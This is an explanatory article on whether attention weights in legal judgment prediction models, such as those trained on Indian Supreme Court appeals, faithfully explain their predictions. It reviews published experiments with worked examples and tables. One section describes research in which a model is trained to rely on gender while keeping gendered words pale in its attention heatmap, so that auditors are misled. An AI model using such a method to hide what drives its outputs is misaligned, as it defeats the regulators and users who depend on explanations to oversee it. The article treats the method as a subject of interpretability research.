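# Attention Weights as Explanations in Legal Prediction Models: Do They Match What Legal Experts Think Matters?

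## What are attention weights, and why read them as an explanation?

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes while it processes a text. Each weight sets how much one part of the text contributes to a weighted sum inside the network, and the weights in one set add up to 1. Models that predict court outcomes often contain an attention layer near their output, and developers can display its weights as a heatmap that shades passages of the judgment darker where the weights are higher. Readers easily take the dark passages for the reasons behind the prediction. This raises two separate questions: whether those passages are the reasons, and whether a lawyer would have picked the same ones. Both answers depend on what the weights are and where in the model they arise.

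### Predicting the outcome of an appeal

In one much-studied task, a program receives a judgment of the Supreme Court of India with the final decision removed and predicts whether the court accepted or rejected the appeal. Malik and colleagues introduced the task in 2021 together with the Indian Legal Documents Corpus (ILDC). According to *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), the larger version of the corpus holds 34,816 judgments from 1947 to April 2020, with 32,305 for training, 994 for validation and 1,517 for testing. Many judgments decide several appeals at once. The correct answer for these is "accept" if the court accepted at least one of the appeals, as Paul, Goyal and colleagues explain in *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022).

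The word "prediction" slightly overstates the task. The input omits only the decision and still includes the court's own discussion of the case, so the task is closer to reading comprehension than to forecasting a case before the hearing. *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* tries a harder version that supplies the facts, statutes and precedents. The easier version has an advantage for studying explanations, though, because the text contains the passages that a lawyer would point to, and a model could in principle rely on them.

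The benchmark asks for an explanation as well as a prediction because its makers intend such systems to aid judges, not replace them, according to Exploration Lab's *Court Judgment Prediction with Explanation (CJPE)*. *Falkor-IRAC* (2026) describes the corpus as the standard benchmark for Indian legal language processing and reports an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 90% for INLegalLlama, a newer and larger language model trained further on Indian legal documents. *Vichara* (2026) still tests its explanations on the 56 ILDC cases that legal experts annotated.

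### Tokens, encoders and training

A neural network computes with numbers, so it splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An encoder takes these vectors and returns a new one for each token that also depends on the rest of the sequence. Most of the legal models discussed here use BERT, the encoder that Devlin and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018), or a descendant of it. The base version has 12 layers, 110 million adjustable parameters and vectors of 768 numbers. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, and most judgments are much longer.

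Training happens in stages. In pre-training, researchers hide some of the tokens in a large body of raw text and adjust the network's parameters until it predicts the hidden tokens well. This requires no human labeling. BERT's pre-training includes a second task, in which the network receives two passages and predicts whether the second follows the first. Through pre-training, the encoder learns general patterns of the language.

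BERT was originally trained on general text, including Wikipedia and books. Legal writing has different vocabulary and syntax, and it assumes a lot of specialist knowledge. *LEGAL-BERT* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2020) therefore compared three ways of using BERT on legal tasks: using it as it is, continuing the gap-filling exercise on legal text (further pre-training), and training from scratch on legal text with a new vocabulary. Paul and colleagues applied further pre-training to two existing legal encoders, using about 5.4 million Indian legal documents. One of the resulting models, InLegalBERT, has over 1.8 million downloads, according to *Falkor-IRAC*.

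Fine-tuning is the last step in every case. Researchers add a few layers on top of the encoder and train the whole network on labelled examples, here judgments each paired with a single yes-or-no outcome. This takes much less time than pre-training. On a single graphics processor, Paul and colleagues needed about 20 days for each round of further pre-training and about 30 hours to fine-tune for the appeal task. Nothing in the fine-tuning data marks which passages matter, so the attention weights take whatever values help to fit the outcomes.

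### Two kinds of attention

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) describes a scheme that covers nearly every form of attention. The network computes a score for each item, converts the scores into weights, and takes the weighted average of the items' vectors. The conversion usually uses the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

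Self-attention is the form inside BERT's layers, and it comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three others: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. Loosely, the query stands for the information a token needs, the key for what a token has on offer, and the value for the content it passes on. The weight of token *j* for token *i*, and the new vector *z* of token *i*, are

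aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √dₖ)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where dₖ is the length of the key vectors. For all tokens at once this is Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and with large scores the softmax function has gradients too small for the network to learn well.

Every token has its own query, so a sequence of *n* tokens produces *n* × *n* weights. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. BERT's base version has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, so a passage of 128 tokens produces 144 tables of 128 × 128 weights, or about 2.4 million numbers.

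Pooling attention is much smaller. It has no query per token, only a single learned vector *c* against which the network scores every part of the document. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) set out the standard version in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*. If hᵢ is the vector of the *i*-th part, then

uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b)

sᵢ = uᵢ · c

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

d = Σᵢ aᵢ hᵢ

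Training sets the values of the matrix *W* and the vectors *b* and *c*. The score is sᵢ, the weight is aᵢ, and the vector for the whole document is *d*. Yang and colleagues compare *c* to a fixed question, asked of every document, about which parts are informative.

Suppose a judgment has only three parts, and vectors have two numbers instead of 768. The scores 0, 1 and 2 are invented.

| Part of the judgment | Score s | exp(s) | Weight a | Vector h | a × h |
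|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Facts | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (3, −1) | (0.27, −0.09) |
| 2. Lower court's ruling | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0.00, 0.24) |
| 3. Supreme Court's reasoning | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (2, 2) | (1.34, 1.34) |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.00 | | (1.61, 1.49) |

The document vector is (1.61, 1.49), and two thirds of the weight is on the court's reasoning. The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 5 to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged, while a part that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.72 times as much weight.

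The classifier then turns the document vector into a prediction. Suppose it subtracts the second number from the first and predicts "accept" when the result is positive. Here the result is 0.12, so it narrowly predicts "accept". The facts add 0.09 × (3 + 1) = 0.36, and the lower court's ruling subtracts 0.24. The court's reasoning has by far the highest weight, but it adds 0.67 × (2 − 2) = 0. The example is contrived, but it illustrates a general point. A weight sets how much of a vector enters the sum, and the effect on the prediction also depends on what is in the vector and how the classifier uses it.

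### From a long judgment to one prediction

Real judgments are too long for the 512-token limit. The common solution is a hierarchical model, which encodes the document piece by piece and then combines the pieces. The version that Paul and colleagues fine-tuned for the appeal task works as follows.

1. The program cuts the judgment into consecutive chunks of 128 tokens, without overlap, and keeps the last 128 chunks. That leaves at most 16,384 tokens. The end gets preference because Malik and colleagues had observed that it holds information useful for the prediction.
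2. A BERT-type encoder processes each chunk separately. Self-attention therefore connects tokens within a chunk and never across chunks.
3. A special marker opens each chunk, and the encoder's output vector for that marker represents the whole chunk.
4. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), which works through a sequence while carrying information along, takes the chunk vectors in order and returns a new vector for each chunk that also reflects its surroundings.
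5. Pooling attention gives every chunk a weight and adds the weighted vectors up into one document vector.
6. A final layer converts the document vector into a number between 0 and 1, from which the "accept" or "reject" follows.

Users usually see the weights from step 5, not those from the transformer layers in step 2. Paul and colleagues also compare the step 5 weights with legal experts' assessments. One practical reason to use these weights is that the pooling layer produces only 128 of them for a full-length judgment, in a single list with one per chunk. The encoder produces some 300 million, spread over layers and heads, and none of them connects a passage directly to the outcome.

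The design limits what the pooling weights could show in two ways. First, they can't single out anything smaller than a chunk of 128 tokens, and a chunk may begin or end mid-sentence. Second, each weight applies to a vector that has already passed through the LSTM, so a high weight on chunk 90 may partly reflect chunk 89 or a more distant passage, though a heatmap will colour only chunk 90.

### Why the weights look like reasons

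Attention weights are appealing as an explanation because they come from the model itself, lie on the path from the text to the prediction, and require no extra computation. They also look like a division of credit, since they are positive and add up to 1. Yang and colleagues named two benefits of attention, better accuracy and insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Part of their evidence was heatmaps of restaurant reviews, where words such as "delicious" and "terrible" stood out. The weight of the word "good" also tended to be higher in reviews with better ratings. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of self-attention. Brauwers and Frasincar go further and call each weight a direct indication of how important a feature vector is relative to the others.

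Learned weights modestly improved accuracy. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their network that gives every part the same weight. It classified 67.0% of one set of Yelp reviews correctly, against 68.2% with learned weights, and 47.8% of film reviews, against 49.4%. The network was nearly as accurate without selective weighting, which is some reason for caution before treating the weights as the core of the decision.

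Legal users have particular reason to want an explanation, because the model in the appeal task outputs only a yes or no. A lawyer who receives "reject" cannot check it against the record, and a party has no reasoning to contest. Nobody can tell whether the prediction rests on the court's treatment of the main issue or on an accident of the text, such as a page header. Paul and colleagues examined attention because it matters whether a model bases its predictions on the appropriate portions of the text. Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable NLLP*, surveyed 40 papers on explanation in legal language processing and found that attention weights were the main method among models that supply their own explanations. According to the survey, judges need to keep control of a system that assists them, lawyers want to analyse how courts think, and people subject to automated decisions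 may claim a "right to explanation".

These groups do not all want the same thing from an explanation. Resck and colleagues point out that a model and a judge can reach the same decision in quite different ways, and ask whether an explanation should describe the legal reasoning or the model's computation. The first helps a reader judge whether the outcome is legally correct, while the second helps to find bias or reliance on irrelevant features. Resck and colleagues conclude that legal users need both. Readers can take a heatmap of attention weights for either kind of explanation, which is much of its appeal and also much of the problem with it.

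### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. In the legal setting, a plausible explanation is one that legal experts would accept or would have given themselves.

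An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each prediction. Its output will read well because the training rewards resemblance to human explanations, but nothing ensures that it reflects the computation that produced the prediction. The reverse can also happen. A classifier might predict "accept" whenever a certain page header appears in the scanned judgment, because that header happened to accompany successful appeals in the training data. A heatmap that colours only the header would be faithful, but no lawyer would consider the header a reason for the decision.

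Jacovi and Goldberg consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more dangerous of the two failures in court. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and wrongly believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. The judge would have been more suspicious of an absurd explanation.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looks sensible. Yet the highlighted tokens would not have influenced any prediction.

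Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation matches a model's inner workings. If they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Passages marked by experts cannot test faithfulness either, because they record what a model should rely on, and an explanation has to account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. The markings that five legal experts made in 56 Indian judgments can therefore show how plausible a model's attention weights are, but not how faithful. Testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model itself, such as deleting the passages with the highest weights and seeing whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass such tests on every input, and they propose asking how faithful an explanation is for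 a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful. When they wrote, researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights were faithful explanations.

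## Do attention weights reveal what drove a prediction?

Attention weights are not a reliable guide to what drove a prediction, at least in the kind of model that legal researchers later adopted. Most of the evidence comes from a 2019 dispute over text classifiers that combine a recurrent encoder, such as an LSTM, with pooling attention. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that very different weights could often produce the same prediction, and concluded that the weights do not explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a trained model that would produce those alternative weights. The models are dated, but researchers still use the experiments. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested.

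### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace used ten datasets. Seven involve choosing between two labels: positive or negative sentiment in single sentences (SST) and in full film reviews (IMDB), drug side effects in tweets, baseball or hockey posts, business or world news, and two medical tasks on hospital discharge summaries, one about diabetes and one about the type of anaemia. The other three tasks are answering questions about CNN news articles, answering questions about short artificial stories, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In the main model, an LSTM reads the text in both directions, pooling attention combines the resulting word vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction. For comparison, they also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately, so a word's vector contains no information about its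 neighbours.

They reasoned that if the weights are faithful, words with high weights should also rank high on other measures of importance. They used two such measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when the word is deleted and the model is run again. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The table gives average values for six of the datasets, with a separate value for each class in two-class tasks.

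| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.35 / 0.32 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.44 / 0.38 |
| Anaemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
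| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. With the averaging encoder, they agree on more than four fifths for IMDB. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM causes the gap. Each of its word vectors can contain information from the whole text, but a heatmap shows each vector's weight as if it applied to a single word.

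Part of the low agreement could be noise, because a long text has many irrelevant words whose order in any ranking is more or less arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but argue that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. Those two measures agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. Jain and Wallace concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the top few words.

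The retrospective *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) credits Neely and colleagues with a more basic objection, that agreement between measures is a good test only if one of them is already nearly correct. Neely and colleagues also found that a range of explanation methods correlate poorly with one another. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the evidence convincing and directed their criticism elsewhere. The objection seems right, since two rankings that disagree can't both be accurate, but the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. The difference between the two encoders is more informative, because it points to a specific reason why weights might mislead.

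### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, without changing the trained model or its word vectors, and took the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model put a high weight on the word "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. Shuffling the weights changed that output by a median of only 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, including texts where a single word had held a large share of the weight.

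Shuffling is blind, so they also searched deliberately for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the output nearly the same. Let *a* be the model's own weights for a text *x*, *a′* the new weights, and ŷ the output. For each text the search solves

maximise JSD(a′, a) subject to TVD(ŷ(x, a′), ŷ(x, a)) ≤ ε

TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of output probabilities. With two labels it is simply the change in the probability of either one. Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are:

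JSD(a′, a) = ½ KL(a′ ‖ m) + ½ KL(a ‖ m), where m = (a′ + a) / 2

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ more. JSD is also 0 for identical weights, but it cannot exceed about 0.69, which it reaches when no word has weight in both sets. The actual search looks for several alternatives at once and also favors those that differ from one another.

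The invented three-part judgment from the previous section shows why such alternatives exist. Its weights were 0.09 on the facts, 0.24 on the lower court's ruling and 0.67 on the Supreme Court's reasoning, and the classifier computed 0.09 × 4 − 0.24 × 1 + 0.67 × 0 = 0.12, a narrow "accept". Weights of 0.224, 0.776 and 0 also give 0.12. The JSD between the two sets is about 0.32, and the second heatmap would leave the Supreme Court's reasoning blank. Infinitely many other sets of weights give the same score, because the classifier reduces three numbers to one. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so its weights can vary in many more ways without changing the score.

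On most of the datasets, Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights with a JSD close to the maximum for a large number of texts. For the film review, the search moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. In other published examples, the output changed by 0.004 for another IMDB review, 0.001 for a baseball post and 0.006 for a news item. Alternatives were only slightly harder to find when the maximum weight was high.

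One exception was that changing the weights did change the output when the model detected diabetes, probably because a few words in the discharge summary are almost enough to identify it. Wiegreffe and Pinter also point out that shuffling the weights had much more effect on the CNN questions, where the model must choose among many possible answers. Weights seem to matter more when the evidence is concentrated in a few places and the output is not a single yes or no.

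### Were the alternative weights real?

Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly object that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the layer that computes them, which is trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace solved for a new set of weights for each text, so they never showed that a single network would produce all the misleading heatmaps. No model produced these weights, so no user would have been shown them as an explanation.

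Jain and Wallace accept that their attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights. They claim only that, since another heatmap yields the same output, one cannot conclude that the model made its prediction *because* of where the weight fell. The shuffling experiment supports this claim better than the adversarial search does. A deliberate search may find a second passage that favours the same outcome, whereas random shuffling seldom moves the weight to one. If the output stays much the same after shuffling, either the wording barely matters or the encoder has spread the evidence over many vectors.

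Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention provides one explanation of a prediction, not necessarily the only one. If a judgment contains two passages that would each justify dismissing an appeal, a heatmap that highlights one isn't wrong just because it omits the other. Jain and Wallace reply that the model should then highlight both, though they accept that some users may be content with one sufficient reason.

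How much the distinction between "an" explanation and "the" explanation helps depends on what the explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say that if an explanation only has to be plausible, the existence of others is no objection, but then human judges have to evaluate it, and Jain and Wallace consulted none. If it has to be faithful, they accept that the demand for a unique explanation is well defined and worth testing. Even if an explanation is one of several, it has to be true of the model, so the highlighted passage must have affected the output, and the distinction doesn't establish that it did.

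### Four tests on whole networks

Wiegreffe and Pinter designed four tests to replace the detached weights. They ran the tests on Jain and Wallace's two-label datasets, except for the tweets, some of which were no longer available. All four tests involve training new models.

They first tested whether the models needed attention by training a version that gives every word the same weight and comparing F1 scores. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, and by less than 0.01 on the news and newsgroup tasks. They dropped the news and newsgroup tasks from further tests, on the principle that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This also removes some of Jain and Wallace's evidence, since shuffling the weights will naturally have little effect on a model that does equally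 well with uniform ones.

Next, they measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary between training runs. Training starts from random values, so they trained eight models that differed only in those values and compared their attention weights. The weights were surprisingly stable on SST but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different weights there. This variation is also a problem for users of heatmaps, because if retraining the same model moves the highlighting to other words, a single heatmap partly reflects the random starting values.

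For the adversarial test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second network to imitate the first network's outputs while producing different weights. With *b* for the original network and *a* for the adversary, each text contributes the following loss, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

Here α stands for a network's attention weights, and a larger λ puts more emphasis on making them different. The adversary must use one set of parameters to compute its weights for every text, so it has much less freedom than a search that handles each text separately. It still succeeded on several datasets. On IMDB, one adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, an average output difference of 0.014 and an average JSD of 0.405. The average JSD was 0.409 on diabetes, 0.481 on anaemia and 0.514 on SST, again with scores close to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter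 take these results to confirm that adversarial weights exist for LSTM models on some tasks, but they add that the original method made such weights seem considerably easier to find than they are.

The remaining test used the network's attention weights in a simpler model. This model processes each word without context and combines the words using weights fixed in advance. If the weights mark informative words, the model should do well. The table shows its F1 scores with weights from four sources.

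| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model performed better with weights from the original LSTM model than with weights it learned itself, and the adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training puts weight on words that relate to the label, and that an adversary cannot easily fake this.

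This is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. The simple model's success shows that the highlighted words are informative about the label, but the LSTM model may not have used those words. The adversarial IMDB model scored 0.905, while the simple model scored only 0.700 with the adversary's weights, so an LSTM model can evidently classify reviews well even when its highest weights are on words that are of little use on their own.

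The trained adversary is limited too because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, it works as a counterexample only if two models with the same predictions also reach them in the same way. They don't endorse that assumption, and it is easy to doubt, since the adversary has different parameters and may compute the same outputs differently. Each network's attention weights could then be faithful to its own computation. The experiment does show that accurate predictions don't guarantee sensible attention weights.

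### Deleting the highest-weighted parts

A more direct approach is to remove whatever has high attention weights and see whether the decision changes. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, did this at the attention layer by setting selected weights to zero, scaling up the rest to sum to 1, and running the classifier on the new document vector. Without the rescaling, the document vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training.

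Applying the method to the invented judgment shows that a section's attention weight can differ from its influence on the prediction. Removing the Supreme Court's reasoning, which has two thirds of the weight, roughly triples the result from 0.12, and the prediction stays "accept". Removing the facts, which have a weight of only 0.09, makes the result negative and changes the prediction to "reject".

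Serrano and Smith tested models on classifying Yahoo questions by topic and on predicting ratings from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Each task had five or ten possible answers. Some of the models were Yang and colleagues' hierarchical attention networks, which have a final attention layer over sentences. Others had one attention layer over all the words.

They first compared removing the top-weighted item with removing a random one. The top item usually had the larger effect, which is some support for attention as an explanation. When the recurrent hierarchical model classified Yahoo questions, removing the top sentence changed the decision but removing a random one did not in 8.7% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. Neither removal changed the decision in 89.6% of cases. This share ranged from 84.2% to 89.6% across the four datasets, even though these models typically weight ten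 sentences or fewer.

One possible explanation is redundancy. If a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences, deleting one may leave enough for the correct answer, even if the model had used the deleted sentence. Serrano and Smith therefore kept removing items from the top of the ranking until the decision changed, and did the same with other rankings. With a good ranking, the decision should change after few removals.

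Ranking items by attention usually did better than ranking them at random. It did worse than ranking them by gradients, which measure how strongly the model's decision responds to a small change in each attention weight. For every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer items to change the decision outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. For ten of these 16 models, the gradient ranking needed fewer items in more than half of all texts. Redundancy cannot explain this result, since both rankings were tested on the same texts. In many cases, a smaller group of items that attention had not ranked at the top was enough to change the decision.

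The encoder again made a large difference. Recurrent models that weight individual words often didn't change their decision until a very large share of the words had been removed. Decisions changed sooner in models with a convolutional encoder, which mixes in only a word's close neighbours, and soonest in models with no encoder. In the models with no encoder, attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better. This result, from a different method and mostly different data, matches Jain and Wallace's contrast between the LSTM and the averaging encoder.

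Serrano and Smith describe attention as a noisy indicator of importance. Their conclusion covers only the final attention layer in text classification. They also applied a fairly low standard, asking whether the weights identify the important *vectors* but not how those vectors relate to the original words.

### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, approached the question from an auditor's side. Suppose a regulator inspects a heatmap to check that a hiring model ignores gender. Could a developer train the model to use gender and keep the gendered words pale? They chose tasks where they knew which words the model needed for full accuracy, and added a penalty to the usual training loss:

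penalty = −λ log(1 − Σᵢ mᵢ aᵢ)

The value mᵢ is 1 for words the developer wants to hide and 0 for all others, so the sum is the total attention weight on hidden words. The penalty is close to zero when this total is close to zero, and it grows without limit as the total approaches 1.

Pruthi and colleagues trained models to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data they had skewed so that gender helped. Their LSTM model was 96.4% accurate with gendered words in the text and 93.3% accurate without them. Those words received 50.3% of the attention weight in the ordinary model. The penalty reduced their share to 0.08% without changing the model's accuracy. In another task, models identified a person's gender from biographies that the researchers had labelled by the pronouns alone. With the penalty, the LSTM model put almost no weight on the pronouns and was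 still 100% accurate, whereas a model that never saw the pronouns was 63.3% accurate.

The method did not always work. For film reviews with an irrelevant sentence attached, hiding the review reduced the LSTM model's accuracy from 76.9% to about 61%, while a BERT model stayed above 90%. Pruthi and colleagues also manipulated models that produce sequences, including an English–German translation system, and quality fell slightly at moderate settings.

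They then showed three people 50 highlighted biographies from each of three LSTM models, all of which used gender and were about 96% accurate. The participants thought that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. Yet they rated the manipulated model's highlighting 2.67 out of 4 as an account of what drove the predictions, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. The third model, an adversary of Wiegreffe and Pinter's type, also hid the role of gender, but its highlighting scored only 1.00 because it tended to put all its weight on one uninformative word. The study had only three participants, though they agreed almost perfectly.

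To find out how the LSTM model did this, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weights on pronouns to exactly zero after training. The model still identified gender correctly in over 99% of cases, so the recurrent layer must have copied the information into the vectors of other words. In the same test, the accuracy of a model with no encoder fell to about 50%. That model could not pass information between words and had instead enlarged the pronouns' vectors, so that a tiny weight multiplied by a large vector still had an effect.

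Most developers do not train their models to deceive, so these results are little evidence of how often ordinary heatmaps mislead. They do show that a low weight on a passage does not prove the model ignored it. Pruthi and colleagues add that any insight from attention would depend on knowing the model's training objective, which an outside auditor may be unable to check.

Ordinary training can also misplace the weights. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) constructed artificial tasks in which exactly one of nine segments determines the right answer. They trained small attention models on 200 examples, without indicating the relevant segment and without any penalty. In two of their examples, the model reached 100% accuracy but gave the relevant segment the highest weight only about 67% of the time. In one of the two, the attention layer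 had learned to score segments of one class lower than the irrelevant ones. The resulting mixture still differed from those for other classes, so the classifier could identify the class. The segments were points in a plane rather than text, and the experiment proves only that such misplacement can happen without an adversary or a recurrent encoder.

### What a fair test would require

Paul and colleagues later used the design that caused the trouble in 2019, a recurrent layer followed by pooling attention, on top of BERT for Indian legal documents. The most similar model in the 2019 experiments is Serrano and Smith's recurrent hierarchical model, which also weights passages. Judgments are much longer than reviews, and the appeal task reduces up to 128 weights to a single yes or no, so many different sets of weights could produce the same output. BERT also mixes information among the tokens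 of each chunk before the LSTM mixes it among chunks. The 2019 experiments give reason to doubt that the weights in Paul and colleagues' model are faithful, but none of them used legal judgments, so settling the question would require testing the model itself.

Such a test has to intervene, because examining attention weights without intervention "cannot establish causality" (*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, 2026). Setting a chunk's weight to zero leaves traces of the chunk in its neighbours' vectors, as the pronoun experiment showed. To find out whether the model used a passage, the tester has to delete it from the text and run the whole model again. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) does this with individual words. However, a judgment with missing text is unlike anything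 in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two complementary measures. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes without the top-ranked passages, and sufficiency is how well the output holds up with only those passages. The two measures can give very different results when the text is redundant. Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, applied similar measures to a model that predicts which statutes are relevant to a case. They cite the argument that attention is "an" explanation, and then test it. Without the top-weighted sentences, the model dropped its prediction in 43.0% of instances for Indian cases but only 12.2% for cases from the European Court of Human Rights. With only those sentences, it repeated the prediction in 70.9% of instances for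 the Indian cases and 90.2% for the European ones. Pawar and colleagues attribute the 12.2% to long, repetitive case descriptions.

These figures are hard to interpret alone because Pawar and colleagues do not report results for equally many random or low-weighted sentences. If random sentences also sufficed 85% of the time, 90.2% would be unimpressive. A fair test needs that comparison, preferably with passages of similar length and position, and with another ranking, such as one based on gradients. *CVTA* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind in a model that forecasts irregular time series, zeroing either the three highest or the three lowest weights. Zeroing the highest consistently made the forecasts worse, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful in that model.

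The test should also include Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls. If uniform weights predict appeals equally well, the learned weights can explain little about the predictions, and if the highlighted chunks change from one training run to the next, results from a single run are not enough. The test should also cover wrong predictions, and it should leave out the experts' markings because they measure plausibility.

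The result will show how faithful attention is for one model on one task, and it may not carry over well to another. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) gives an example from a system that detects faked speech. The correlation between attention and measured causal effect was 0.62 on one benchmark task and −0.28 on another, where it was not statistically significant. Both tasks used the same attention mechanism, and its maps were numerically stable on each.

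## Does the answer change for the self-attention inside transformers?

Self-attention weights are even harder to interpret than pooling weights, and on their own they are no more reliable for explaining a prediction. The classifier directly uses the sum that the pooling weights produce, but most of the weights from BERT's 144 heads affect the prediction only through several more layers. Researchers have proposed various corrections, and the more successful ones combine the weights with other information, such as gradients or the measured effect of deleting words.

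### What a single weight leaves out

A transformer's attention heads do different things. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) tested each of BERT's heads on grammatically annotated text. In one head, direct objects put their highest weight on their verb 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always guessing the word at the best fixed distance. No single head did well on grammatical relations overall, and four heads put more than half of their weight on the previous token. A heatmap's highlights therefore depend heavily on which head and layer it shows.

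Attention weights also don't reflect the other steps in a layer. A residual connection adds each token's old vector to the output of the heads, layer normalisation rescales the sum, and a feed-forward network transforms the result.

From the second layer on, the heads also combine vectors that no longer represent single words. Suppose a chunk has only three tokens: the opening marker, "appeal" and "dismissed". The model has two layers with one head each, and the classifier uses the marker's final vector. The weights below are invented.

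| Token and layer | Weight on marker | Weight on "appeal" | Weight on "dismissed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, layer 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "appeal", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| "dismissed", layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Marker, layer 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

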